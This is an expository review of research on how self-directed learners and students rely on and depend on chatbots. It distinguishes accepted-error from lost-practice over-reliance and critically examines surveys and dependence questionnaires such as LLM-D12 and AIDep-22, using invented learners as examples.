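# Over-reliance on chatbots in everyday learning, as learners perceive it and as researchers measure it

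## What reliance, over-reliance and dependence mean for a learner

In learning, over-reliance on a chatbot means relying on it in a way that leads the learner into mistakes or leaves them with less skill than their own effort would have built. A learner can have either problem without the other, and much of the confusion in this field comes from using one word for both.

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a conversational product built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Everyday learning is learning that people direct themselves, outside or alongside a course, for a hobby, a practical skill, their work or their studies. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of 776 people, counts deliberate self-teaching, incidental learning, and voluntary use of a chatbot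 alongside formal education as this kind of learning. Usually nobody sets a syllabus or marks the result, so a self-taught learner can go for months without anyone else checking what they can do.

Learning of this kind is now common. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) polled 1,505 US adults in May and found that 65% had used an LLM in the past week. Of the LLM users in the sample, 77% said they used chatbots for self-directed, informal learning. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) reported smaller numbers because its questions were narrower and its April poll covered US adult citizens whether or not they used AI. It found that 40% had at some time used AI to get clarification on a complex topic, and 23% to help them learn a new skill or hobby.

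### Use, trust and reliance

Nora, an invented learner, is the treasurer of a small choir. She spends a month teaching herself spreadsheet formulas with a chatbot so that she can track who has paid.

Nora uses the chatbot each time she types a question. Her use can be described by how often, how long and for what purpose she uses it, but this reveals little about what she gets out of it. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports more than 460 million US messages a week about classwork and homework in term time, but the company adds that its analysis does not yet establish how many of these exchanges are productive practice and how many are a search for quick answers. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) argues that asking whether students use AI is no longer informative at universities. A 2026 survey found that 95% of UK undergraduates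 use AI in some way, so knowing that a student uses it does not distinguish someone who weighs every suggestion from someone who submits whatever comes back.

Reliance begins when Nora acts on the chatbot's output. She pastes the formula into her sheet, or changes her own formula because its version looks different. Reliance is behaviour that someone watching her screen could record.

Trust is an attitude, which Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe as a willingness to be vulnerable based on good expectations of how another will act. Trust inclines people to rely, but so do deadlines, heavy workloads and curiosity, so reliance doesn't always match trust. In think-aloud sessions and interviews, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found students who relied heavily on AI even though they openly doubted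 its competence, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. It was easy to reach, and asking it involved none of the social discomfort of asking a human expert. Conversely, Nora might trust the chatbot completely but rarely paste anything into it, because she likes working formulas out.

For this reason *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires and tests for competent AI use, argues for scoring trust, reliance and dependency separately. Good judgement depends on whether a person's trust changes with evidence about how well the system performs, and on whether their actions suit the risk of the task, so a high or low trust score cannot show it alone.

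### Two meanings of over-reliance

Researchers in human-AI interaction took their concept of over-reliance from older research on automation, in which a person over-relies by accepting wrong advice and under-relies by rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes the ideal as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, apply the definition to chatbots as "users accepting incorrect LLM recommendations". This section calls that the accepted-error meaning of over-reliance. To study it, they planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies, had 77 participants work with it on three tasks, and looked at to what extent the errors remained in the finished work.

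That meaning of over-reliance requires a right answer to measure against. Hossain and Nawmi point out that a student drafting an essay with a chatbot often has none, because there is no single recommendation to accept or reject and no correct version of the paragraph. The worry in such cases is less about one bad decision than about how months of assisted writing affect the writer. Many education researchers therefore use "over-reliance" to mean that the learner lets the chatbot do work that the learner needed to do in order to learn. In this sense, which can be called the lost-practice meaning, a learner may over-rely on a chatbot even when its output is faultless.

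The lost-practice meaning has spread beyond education. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as risks of AI, uses "over-reliance" to mean delegating tasks at the expense of one's own capabilities. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats reliance as excessive at the level where users score below 0.33 on questions about the system they had worked with. This threshold does not take errors into account. The paper found a weak link between heavy reliance and poor recall (a correlation of −0.145), and one cluster of users relied heavily but remembered the system well. Delegating a lot evidently does not always mean understanding little, though it may sometimes lead to it.

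Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance as adopting an output when it is wrong or delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable, which covers both meanings. A reader who sees the claim that learners over-rely on chatbots therefore has to find out which of the two the researchers measured.

### Offloading and dependence

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task. It can be harmless, as with a shopping list. *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (Lodge and Loble, 2026) distinguishes good offloading from bad using cognitive load theory, an account of teaching based on the narrow limits of working memory. Some of the effort in learning comes from the difficulty of the material itself (intrinsic load), and some from confusing instructions or a distracting layout (extraneous load). Offloading the extraneous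 part leaves a learner more attention for the material, but offloading the intrinsic part skips the effort that builds lasting knowledge, which psychologists call a desirable difficulty.

For Nora, the dividing line might depend on what she set out to learn. If the chatbot tidies the date format in a file from the bank, she loses none of that learning. If it works out when a payment counts as late and turns that condition into a formula, it has done her exercise for her. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind of request answer offloading and contrasts it with asking for just enough help to carry on alone. A learner can make either kind of request with the same tool and on the same topic.

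Dependence is a lasting state in which a person functions worse, or feels unable to function, without the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a pattern of substituting the machine's process for one's own. Either can arise without the other. Hossain and Nawmi note that some questionnaires treat dependence as a disposition that includes emotional attachment and loss of control, but a student can hand over whole writing tasks without feeling either. How dependent a person feels may therefore not match how well they function without a chatbot.

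Deskilling is a narrower term than dependence. It strictly means losing a skill one had, and a beginner has little skill to lose. The risk for Nora is that she never acquires the skill, which is harder to notice because nothing gets worse.

### One learner, three versions of her month

Suppose that every formula Nora pastes is correct. She asks for one that totals each member's payments and another that flags members who have fallen behind, and her totals match the bank statement. At the end of the month the internet connection fails, and she cannot write a single formula in a blank sheet. Under the accepted-error meaning she has not over-relied on the chatbot, but under the lost-practice meaning almost all her use of it was over-reliance. She is also dependent on it for this task, because she does the task worse without it. She has not been deskilled, because she could not write formulas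 a month ago either.

Now suppose that Nora asks the chatbot something every day and checks every answer. She types her own attempt first, asks why it fails, and tries the suggested fix on three members whose totals she already knows. Her use is heavy, and so is her reliance, because she follows much of the output. She shows no sign of either kind of over-reliance. Only a test without a chatbot, not a count of her questions, could show whether she is dependent. Her checking helps, but if she only ever compares finished formulas with known totals, she may become good at checking formulas and still be unable to write one.

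Or suppose that she hardly asks the chatbot anything and writes nearly everything herself. Once, she asks for a formula to look up each member's fee in a separate list. The chatbot returns one that uses VLOOKUP but leaves out the last argument. Without that argument, the spreadsheet looks for an approximate match, which works only on a sorted list. Nora's list is in the order people joined, so the formula can return the wrong member's fee without warning. She copies it, and the choir's accounts are now wrong. On this occasion she has over-relied on the chatbot, in the accepted-error meaning. But she uses it little and has given up almost no practice, so she would have no reason to call herself dependent.

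### When the chatbot makes no mistakes

Over-reliance is hard to measure when Nora pastes only correct formulas. A count of the errors she accepted would be zero, the same as an expert's, even though she may have learned nothing.

Maier and colleagues ran an experiment that came close to her situation. In August 2026, they had 704 adults in the UK practise fraction arithmetic and then take a six-question test without help. Most participants had an LLM assistant during practice, which gave guidance by default and a full answer only on explicit request. Before the study, the researchers had revised the assistant until every number it stated was correct in three complete runs through 55 sample messages, so participants had almost no errors to accept.

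Access to the assistant did not clearly harm test performance. People who practised with it, with no further intervention, got 77% of the practice questions right, compared with 68% for people who practised alone. On the unaided test, they got 62% and 65% right respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, among the 558 participants who had the assistant, the odds of getting a test question right were 32% lower for each additional 10 percentage points in the share of practice questions on which a person asked for the complete answer. General trust in AI did not significantly predict who asked for complete answers.

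That 32% figure is a correlation and probably overstates the support for the lost-practice account. People who were unsure of their fractions asked for more answers, and they would have done worse on the test anyway. The researchers adjusted for confidence, but a single self-rating is a rough measure of prior ability. The randomised part of the study is better evidence. After each practice question, some participants saw a short note on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. These notes roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half. The test estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. Still, behaviour and unaided performance changed in the directions that the lost-practice meaning predicts, in a setting where almost nothing would count as over-reliance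 under the accepted-error meaning.

The two meanings diverge further as chatbots improve. Suppose Nora asks for 100 formulas in a month and pastes all of them unread. She accepts ten errors if one formula in ten is wrong, and one error if one in a hundred is wrong, but she misses the same amount of practice either way. A researcher who tracked only accepted errors would see a tenfold improvement and might credit Nora with it, even though only the chatbot had changed. Rarer errors might even reduce the thinking done by learners who still check the chatbot's answers, because checking would feel pointless, though this is conjecture.

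### Calculators, reference books and sensible offloading

Many adults are slow at long division without a calculator, and hardly anyone considers this a problem. It is not obvious why relying on a chatbot should be different.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is well bounded, and mistakes usually do little harm. They argue that LLMs, by contrast, are not reliably correct across everything people ask of them. They add that the capacities at risk, such as critical reasoning, writing and judgement, are connected with one another and underlie much else, including the ability to evaluate what a chatbot produces.

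The point about reliability weakens as models improve. The point about foundations will last longer because it does not depend on errors, but it is an argument about what could happen, not a measurement of what has. It also applies to some kinds of everyday learning more than others. It applies less to spreadsheet formulas, for example, which are nearly as well bounded as arithmetic. If Nora only wants to get the choir's accounts done, and the chatbot is there whenever she does them, her dependence on it is much like anyone's dependence on a calculator.

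The comparison no longer holds once Nora wants to learn. A calculator does the multiplication, but its user still has to decide what to multiply. Lodge and Loble observe that a chatbot, unlike a simple calculator, can do the summarising, analysing and composing through which people ordinarily learn. A manual explains what VLOOKUP does, but Nora has to recognise that her problem calls for it, find the entry and fit the example to her own columns, whereas a chatbot can return the formula with her column letters already in it. Terzimehić and colleagues make a similar point about search engines, which leave the learner to sift and interpret several sources. Someone who cannot manage without the manual still gets practice each time they open it, which may not be true of someone who cannot manage without the chatbot.

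Even a person who wants to learn still has good reason to offload some of the work. Attention is limited, and Maier and colleagues cite earlier research in which offloading freed mental capacity and improved memory for new material. In Lodge and Loble's example, a writer who leaves the grammar check to a machine can think harder about the argument. According to research that Maier and colleagues review, withholding direct answers can also discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and some users find a way round the restriction. Nora's time is also limited, so she may reasonably decide to learn how to total and filter a list and never learn how dates work.

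Handing a skill over to the chatbot harms the learner if she wanted that skill for its own sake, or will one day need it without the chatbot, perhaps in a test for a new job. It also harms her if she needs the skill to recognise a bad formula. In that case the two meanings of over-reliance are linked, because a month of lost practice leaves her less able to notice that a VLOOKUP formula is missing an argument.

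### What a learner can misjudge

All of this describes Nora from the outside. If someone asks her whether she depends on the chatbot too much, her answer is her perceived dependence, whether she gives it in an interview or by ticking a box on a scale. Measured dependence is what researchers infer from her behaviour, her records or her test results, without taking her word for it. The closeness of her judgement to the measured value is her calibration. She can be well calibrated on one matter and badly on another, because a question about depending "too much" bundles together at least four things that she could get wrong:

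1. How much she uses the chatbot. She may remember a few questions a week when her account history holds several a day.
2. How critically she accepts its output. She may think of herself as someone who checks, on the strength of the two or three formulas she did check.
3. How much she has learned. A formula that makes sense on the screen can feel like a formula she could have written.
4. How she would do without it. She may expect to cope on a blank sheet and find that she cannot, or dread the blank sheet and cope quite well, because she knew more than she thought or because she still has the manual.

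## What everyday learners say about their own reliance

Most people who teach themselves with a chatbot do not think it is making them worse at solving problems. Yet in some surveys of students, half or more say they depend on AI. The answers may differ because the two groups are different kinds of learners, or because they were asked different kinds of questions.

### A survey of everyday learners in Germany

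The fullest evidence on self-directed learners comes from Terzimehić and colleagues. In February 2025 they recruited people in Germany through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They required fluent English and balanced the numbers of men and women, but did not select by age, occupation or experience with AI. They dropped 25 people who contradicted themselves about their LLM use, leaving 776 with an average age of just under 32. Fifteen had never used an LLM, and 83 used one but not for learning. The other 678 answered the questions about learning.

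Those 678 learners resemble Nora, the choir treasurer, more than the students in most studies do. About 54% used LLMs to learn about a hobby or personal interest and 48% to learn a practical skill, although 47% used them in higher education. Nearly nine in ten learned mostly alone.

The learners rated eight statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Terzimehić and colleagues present all eight under the heading of over-reliance, but only some concern harm to independent problem-solving, critical thinking and contact with other people. The others concern how useful the content is and how much misinformation it contains. The researchers wrote the questionnaire themselves, partly from a draft by ChatGPT, rather than using one of the multi-item scales psychologists have built to score dependence.

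The researchers chart the answers and describe them in words. A "notable proportion" of learners disagreed that LLMs hinder independent problem-solving, and learners mostly rejected the idea that LLMs impede critical thinking. Views on social contact were more mixed. Most learners agreed that LLMs give helpful and informative content, but also that misinformation remains a problem and that they have to check facts.

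Learners can disagree that a chatbot harms their problem-solving without denying that they rely on it. Nora could sincerely disagree with the statement whether she checks each formula or pastes them all in unread.

The survey may also have missed some of the people who worry most. Two of the 15 people who had never used an LLM gave excessive reliance as a reason, and one person in that group did not want to become "lazy". These numbers are tiny, but 91% of the learners said they would probably keep using LLMs for learning, so the judgments about whether the tool was bad for them came mostly from people who expected to continue.

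Misinformation was the most common complaint, chosen by 68% of learners, yet 301 people who expressed this concern also used LLMs to verify information. That looks like a risk of over-reliance, in the sense of accepting a chatbot's errors, but it doesn't show that they over-relied, because they may have checked other sources too.

Terzimehić and colleagues' survey measured only part of perceived dependence, and it did not measure reliance from behaviour. The researchers did not read conversation logs, plant mistakes in a chatbot's replies or test people without AI help. The only questions with right answers were five about how AI works and its limits.

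### Who worries about relying too much

Terzimehić and colleagues also sorted the learners into types with latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers. The sorting used answers about learners' devices, their learning settings and the tasks they gave the LLM, but not their answers about over-reliance. It produced four groups of roughly equal size.

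| Type | Share of learners | Where they learn | What they use LLMs for | Main devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured Knowledge Builders | 23.8% | Higher education (71%) | Summarising (77%), understanding concepts (67%) | Laptop (80%) |
| Self-Guided Explorers | 26.1% | Hobbies (85%), practical skills (65%) | Finding facts (72%), solving problems (54%) | Smartphone (91%) |
| Analytical Problem Solvers | 24.4% | Work (47%), higher education (45%) | Solving problems (64%) | Desktop computer (98%) |
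| Adaptive Power Users | 25.7% | Hobbies (69%), work (68%), higher education (59%) | Summarising (94%), explaining concepts (87%), brainstorming (84%) | Smartphone (81%), desktop computer (65%) |

The researchers then tested whether people's attitudes and traits predicted their type, with the Adaptive Power Users as the comparison group. Each extra point of concern about over-reliance was associated with about 21% lower odds of being a Self-Guided Explorer rather than an Adaptive Power User (coefficient −0.24, p = .015). The analysis adjusted for age, gender, privacy concerns, AI knowledge, enthusiasm for technology and how effective the person thought LLMs were.

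People who used LLMs for nearly everything worried somewhat more than people who used them mainly for hobbies and practical skills, but also rated LLMs as more effective than the other groups did. Concern seems to rise with breadth of use, which is a small piece of evidence that the heaviest users do notice problems.

This is a very small piece of evidence, though. The model had seven predictors and three comparisons, which makes 21 coefficients, and about one in 20 would fall below p = .05 by chance if there were no real effects. Terzimehić and colleagues report no similar difference in concern between the Power Users and the other two types. The data also can't show whether broad use makes people worry or whether people who think a lot about AI both use it more widely and worry about it more.

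### Two incompatible answers about time

The survey includes two figures for time spent learning with LLMs, so readers can check how well respondents could describe their own use.

One of them concerns an average weekday. About 53% of learners said they spent less than 30 minutes a day, 21% said 30 to 60 minutes, 15% said one to two hours and 11% said more than two hours. Suppose that everybody was at the very bottom of their band, so that the lightest users spent no time at all. The average would then be

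0.21 × 30 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.11 × 120 = 28.5 minutes a day,

or about 142 minutes over five weekdays. The true average implied by these answers must be higher, since few people can have been exactly at the bottom of a band, and weekends are left out.

The other figure is time per week, which had a mean of 47 minutes and a median of 20. That mean is too low to account for the heaviest users. If 11% of learners spent at least two hours on each of five weekdays, the mean for the whole sample would be at least 66 minutes a week, even if nobody else used a chatbot.

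The two questions may have measured different things. Almost 60% of the learners used LLMs at least weekly but not daily, and they might have answered the weekday question by describing a weekday when they used one. If the average learner used an LLM on fewer than two days a week, the minimum of 28.5 minutes a day would fit the weekly mean. This doesn't explain the heaviest users' answers, which would be consistent only if they rarely used an LLM but did so for more than two hours at a time. Learners might also have counted only active typing in one answer and the whole study session in the other.

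Neither figure reliably shows how much these people used LLMs. Judging over-reliance is different from estimating use, so the mismatch does not show that they were wrong about over-reliance. But "too reliant" has no common unit of measurement, whereas use can at least be reported in minutes.

### The studies behind the "disparity"

Terzimehić and colleagues describe a disparity between their respondents' answers and other research. They argue that other studies associate heavy use with poorer work, while users may not see their reliance as a problem. They suggest several explanations, including a feeling of control, and overconfidence among less skilled users. These explanations are needed only if the disparity is real, and it is based on comparing people in Germany with different people in other studies.

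In *Does generative AI help in learning programming*, Lepp and Kaimre (2025) surveyed 231 students on an object-oriented programming course at the University of Tartu in Estonia and compared the students' chatbot use with their academic performance. Students who used chatbots more often tended to have lower scores.

The students reported their own chatbot use, so the study doesn't provide a separate measure of behaviour to compare with self-reports. PsyPost's *Frequent AI chatbot use associated with lower grades among computer science students* recommends that future research analyse usage logs instead. It also notes that struggling students may simply be more likely to turn to chatbots. Lepp and Kaimre likewise write that the link with lower grades probably arises because weaker students rely more on study aids.

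They also found that most students had used AI for coding tasks but few used it weekly, which they took as a sign of "no dependency yet". So the study that is supposed to show that learners overlook their reliance found little dependence. According to a less cautious account for the general public, Research in Estonia's *AI may hinder students performance* (2025), the finding suggests that unguided use and over-reliance may hinder learning. That may be so, but a correlation with self-reported frequency of use cannot separate over-reliance from ordinary use or from a weak student's reasonable decision to get help. Some of the Tartu students, for example, used chatbots to translate Python code into Java, which helped them learn a new language.

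The other, older study, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), compared LLMs with ordinary web search for students' scientific inquiry. The LLM reduced students' mental effort, but also the depth of their inquiry. This fits the lost-practice meaning of over-reliance quite well. But comparing two tools on a task does not measure dependence, and chatbots have changed a great deal since 2024.

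So neither study shows that the German learners misjudged themselves. To show that, researchers would have to ask people about their reliance and then measure it in the same people.

### Students who say they depend on AI

Chinese students sounded much less comfortable with their own reliance. *超九成受访大学生将AI作为“全能学伴”* (roughly, "More than nine in ten students surveyed treat AI as an all-round study companion"; 刘, 程 and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,032 university students that the newspaper *China Youth Daily* published in July 2026. Of these students, 47% used AI for study nearly every day.

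When asked how long-term use had affected them, 49% said they habitually relied on AI when they met a problem and did not want to work it out themselves. Over-reliance had left 47% with a shallow understanding and weak memory of the material, by their own account. Core abilities such as problem-solving and writing were gradually declining, according to 44%, and 36% said they had become lazier and much less willing to learn actively.

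Of the same students, 62% also said that they did the core of the work themselves and used AI only for ideas or for organising material. Another 27% said they had AI produce a first draft and then revised it heavily, and the remaining 11% used its output with few or no changes. If everyone answered both questions, at least one student in ten must have said both that they habitually relied on AI and that they did the core work themselves. These answers don't contradict each other, because a student can ask AI first every time and still write every sentence, though that student may not have done the thinking.

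The newspaper interviewed students whose experiences match both meanings of over-reliance, losing practice and accepting errors. Song Haoyun, who studies English, practised speaking only with AI and then found that he stalled in conversation with real people. He also lost many marks on the translation and gap-filling questions in an end-of-term test, which he blamed on no longer working through sentences himself. Liu Jiahao, who studies aircraft manufacturing, copied AI-generated code into an assignment and got results that did not match the measured data at all.

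In the United States, the student social network Fizz published its own survey, *Gen Z Wants to Quit AI, But Can’t*, in November 2026. Among college students who used AI several times a day, 67.6% said that their schoolwork would become much harder without it, compared with 4.4% of students who never used it. This question comes close to measuring dependence in the strict sense, but the answers are still predictions, and some of those students might cope well after a bad first week.

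The fifteenfold gap between the groups, which Fizz emphasizes, is unsurprising because students who never used AI have little reason to expect to miss it. A survey at one point in time also cannot show that the heaviest users "are becoming dependent", as the press release puts it. Many students dropped out during the survey, with 9,727 answering the first question and 5,282 completing the last. The survey does show that students can rely on AI without approving of it, since one in five of those who used it several times a day said they would permanently ban it.

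In *When AI Thinks for Us*, Farhat (2026) interviewed 45 regular ChatGPT users in France. *Heavy ChatGPT use linked to intellectual laziness and social isolation* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they were aged 18 to 25 and used it daily, and that each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. One student used to take notes and review them, but now just asked ChatGPT and felt that their memory had weakened. Others had begun to seek ChatGPT's approval for small decisions, such as word choice in a simple email. One user felt "completely paralyzed without it" when the service went down in the middle of a work project.

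Not everyone in the group described a decline. Some gave ChatGPT the tedious work of structuring data or summarising dense text and saved their energy for harder reasoning. Others used its output as a starting point when they were stuck, and some felt more confident about difficult tasks as a result.

In the abstract, Farhat describes the findings as revealing weaker memory retention, but the interviews included no memory test. They show that some people feel their memory has weakened, but can't show how common that feeling is. Farhat set out to document the downsides of handing mental effort to a machine and chose people who used ChatGPT every day, which is a sensible way to learn what dependence feels like but a poor way to estimate how many people are dependent.

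### Why the answers differ

A survey of American adults partly explains the contrast. For the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), the polling firm SSRS questioned 500 LLM users in January 2025, a month before the German survey. About half of them (51%) used LLMs mainly for personal, informal learning and planning, so they were fairly similar to the German learners. They also answered several questions that touched on reliance.

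When SSRS asked respondents how LLMs had affected their problem-solving skills, only 7% said these had got worse, and 45% said they had improved. But when it asked half the sample whether they had ever felt they were becoming too dependent on the LLM for answers instead of thinking things through, 33% said yes. It asked the other half whether they had ever felt lazy or felt that they were taking a too-easy shortcut, and 50% said yes.

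With only about 250 people in each half, the last two figures have margins of error of seven or eight percentage points. Even so, the gap between 7% and 50% is large for two questions about how LLMs affect people like these, asked in the same few days. One reason is that asking whether people have "ever" felt something includes those who felt it rarely. Of the 33% who had felt too dependent, about half said it had not happened very often, and only 4% of everyone asked had felt it a lot of times. Another reason is that people who say they felt lazy about a shortcut are judging one afternoon's work, while those who report a decline in their problem-solving are judging themselves.

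The German statement about independent problem-solving resembles the question that drew 7%. If Terzimehić and colleagues had asked whether people had ever felt too dependent, a substantial minority might well have said yes. That is a guess, but it doesn't require that German and American learners differ or that learners misjudge their own reliance.

Wording does not explain all of the difference, because the statement that core abilities were declining, which 44% of the students in the *China Youth Daily* survey accepted, is also about lasting harm. Part of that gap may come from the format. The American question let people say that their skills had improved, stayed much the same or got worse, so someone who had gained in one respect and lost in another had to give an overall verdict. The Chinese students could choose several effects from a list, and the five that the newspaper reports are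 all harmful. A student who thinks that AI has helped on balance can still tick a harm, and a mild suspicion counts the same as a serious worry.

In the German survey, agreeing with the statements meant admitting harm, and most learners disagreed. The agree-disagree format probably did not inflate this result, because people who respond to such statements without much thought tend to agree with them.

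How much people use AI also matters. Nearly half of the Chinese students used it almost every day, while 20% of the German learners used it daily for at least one learning task. Farhat interviewed only daily users, and in the Fizz survey heavy users were far more likely than non-users to expect trouble without AI. If dependence grows with use, higher numbers among students are to be expected and may be accurate.

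The date is a weaker explanation, because the American answers show that people were already willing to admit to feeling dependent in January 2025. Chatbots were more capable by 2026, and students had had another year to build habits, but we can't tell how much difference that made without asking similar people the same question in both years.

Students may answer differently from everyday learners because they sit exams, often without a chatbot, and can discover there what they cannot do. Song found out in a test, but Nora has no such test. Students also hear teachers warn about AI, and may repeat those warnings when asked about their own habits. Taking exams would make students' answers more accurate than everyday learners' answers, while repeating teachers' warnings would make them less accurate.

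Some survey results are opinions about other people, though they can look like admissions. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, surveyed 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth College, 332 incoming students there, and 1,003 students elsewhere in the United States. The students reported much more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves. Among the Dartmouth undergraduates, 92% agreed that using AI harms writing skills, but a student can believe that without believing that their own writing has suffered. Rogelberg, in *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy*, describes a survey in which nearly 80% of Gen Z respondents said AI was making people lazier. That figure is weak evidence of how many would call themselves lazy, and it is not comparable with the 49% of Chinese students who were describing their own habits.

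## Questionnaires that score dependence on AI

Answers to a single question about dependence can change a great deal with the question's wording. Psychologists try to reduce this problem by asking many questions about the same thing and adding up the answers. Several research groups have built such questionnaires, called scales, for dependence on AI. The total is still a score for perceived dependence, although a number looks more like a measurement than one ticked box does.

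### How researchers build a scale

For *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) wrote 26 statements based on a theory of why people come to depend on LLMs. Some concerned productivity or relying on the LLM for decisions, and others concerned feeling understood by it or treating it as a companion. In spring 2025, people in the UK rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and the team analysed answers from 526 of them.

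The next step was factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. If people who share private details with an LLM also tend to feel less alone when they use it, one underlying tendency, or factor, may explain both answers. The researchers explored the grouping in one half of the sample and tested it in the other. They ended with 12 statements and two factors:

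- Instrumental dependence has six statements, such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions".
- Relationship dependence has six, such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion".

Two factors fitted the answers much better than one, which is a good reason to score them separately. But factor analysis only shows which answers go together, and the researchers choose a name for each group by reading the statements. Four of the six instrumental statements are about making decisions and none mentions learning, so "dependence in decision-making" would be an equally good name for that group.

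Seven of the original 26 statements dropped out of LLM-D12 after failing an early check that agreement rises steadily with a person's overall level of dependence. One asked whether people would perform just as well without the LLM, which is close to what dependence means for a learner. Yankouskaya and colleagues take the loss of such statements as a sign that dependence on LLMs differs from internet addiction, but the statements may have failed because of their wording. All seven were worded in reverse, so that agreeing meant being less dependent, and only eight of the original 26 were worded this way. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, note that reversed statements often perform worse because people find them harder to process or interpret them inconsistently.

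Researchers then check internal consistency, or how strongly the answers within a scale go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. If all the statements have a similar spread of answers, alpha depends only on the number of statements, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Researchers usually accept an alpha above 0.70. The instrumental part of LLM-D12 reached 0.84, which for six statements implies an average correlation of about 0.47 between them, and the relationship part reached 0.91. At these values, one oddly worded statement will not change a person's score much. But six statements about enjoying chatbots could reach the same alpha without measuring dependence. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress*, which used a Chinese translation of another dependence scale, also cautions that reliability in a sample does not by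 itself establish validity.

Evidence of validity usually comes from correlations with other scales. Yankouskaya and colleagues also asked their respondents about internet addiction, trust in their main LLM, attitudes to AI and enjoyment of effortful thinking. Together, these measures accounted for 36% of the variation in instrumental dependence. People who reported more internet addiction, more trust and more acceptance of AI had higher scores. One would expect this if the scale measures dependence, but also if it measures enthusiasm for AI, particularly as acceptance of AI was the strongest predictor.

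Tran and colleagues tested a Spanish translation on 386 people in Spain. They found the same two factors, with alphas of 0.86 and 0.85, but the model fitted less well. A common index of misfit, for which values up to 0.08 count as adequate, was 0.10 for the Spanish data and 0.076 for the British data.

The average scores for the individual statements add up to an instrumental score of about 16 in Spain and 21 in the UK, on a scale from 6 to 36. These scores are surprising because Tran and colleagues included only people who used an LLM almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one. The participants in Spain may have been less dependent, or they may have been less inclined to agree with the statements. Finding the same two factors in both countries does not show which explanation is correct.

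### Four kinds of dependence in one score

LLM-D12 is for adults in general, but *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale for students, the AIDep-22. After five experts reviewed a draft of 26 statements, the researchers cut it to 22. They tested the scale on two samples of 400 students at one university in southwest China and found four factors.

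| Factor | Statements | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional dependence | 5 | "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI." |
| Functional dependence | 6 | "I can no longer manage complex academic tasks without the assistance of AI." |
| Cognitive dependence | 5 | "I often ask AI for answers directly without thinking for myself first." |
| Loss of control | 6 | "I know I shouldn't rely too much on AI, but I can't control myself." |

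The cognitive statements come closest to measuring over-reliance in the sense of lost practice. Students rate every statement from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues call an average below 2.5 low dependence, 2.5 to 3.49 moderate, and 3.5 or more high. These bands make the scores easier to read, but the researchers set them by dividing up the answer scale, not by finding the score at which students begin to struggle without AI.

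The whole scale had an alpha of 0.87 in the first sample, slightly higher than that of the instrumental part of LLM-D12. But by the formula above, 22 statements need an average correlation with each other of only about 0.23 to reach that value. The four factors correlated only weakly in the second sample, at 0.21 to 0.26. A student may let AI do most of their thinking yet feel no distress without it and have no trouble stopping, and the total score doesn't show this.

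Wu and colleagues checked the questionnaire's validity by comparing its scores with students' academic self-efficacy, meaning their confidence in their ability to study. The correlation was −0.46, and the researchers conclude that dependence undermines confidence. Part of this correlation arises because the questionnaire itself asks about confidence. One of its functional statements is "I feel inadequate in my studies without the support of AI". Low confidence might also lead students to use AI.

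Wu and colleagues also compared the scores with what they call behavioural indicators of AI use, though these too came from the students' own answers. Dependence correlated 0.48 with the variety of uses students reported, 0.37 with frequency and only 0.12 with duration. They infer that time spent is a weaker sign of dependence than breadth or frequency, but the correlation with duration may also be low because students are bad at estimating time.

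### One learner, two scores

Nora, the choir treasurer who pastes every formula unread, shows how much the choice of scale matters. She makes the choir's decisions herself and closes the chatbot as soon as she has her formula. On the six instrumental statements of LLM-D12, she gives a 4 for feeling pleased when she completes tasks with the chatbot and only 1s and 2s for the rest. Her total is 12, far below the British average of 21.

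For AIDep-22, suppose she counts learning spreadsheets as her studies. She strongly agrees that she asks for answers without thinking first and that she relies on AI instead of attempting a problem. She disagrees that her ability to solve problems has declined, because she could not write formulas before either. She has never tried to cut down on using AI, so she strongly disagrees with all the statements about loss of control.

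Omar, another invented learner, writes all his own formulas but talks over every choice with a chatbot, from what to learn next to whether to change jobs.

| Score | Range | Nora | Omar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-D12, instrumental (total) | 6 to 36 | 12 | 28 |
| AIDep-22, emotional (average) | 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| AIDep-22, functional (average) | 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| AIDep-22, cognitive (average) | 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
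| AIDep-22, loss of control (average) | 1 to 5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| AIDep-22, all 22 statements (average) | 1 to 5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

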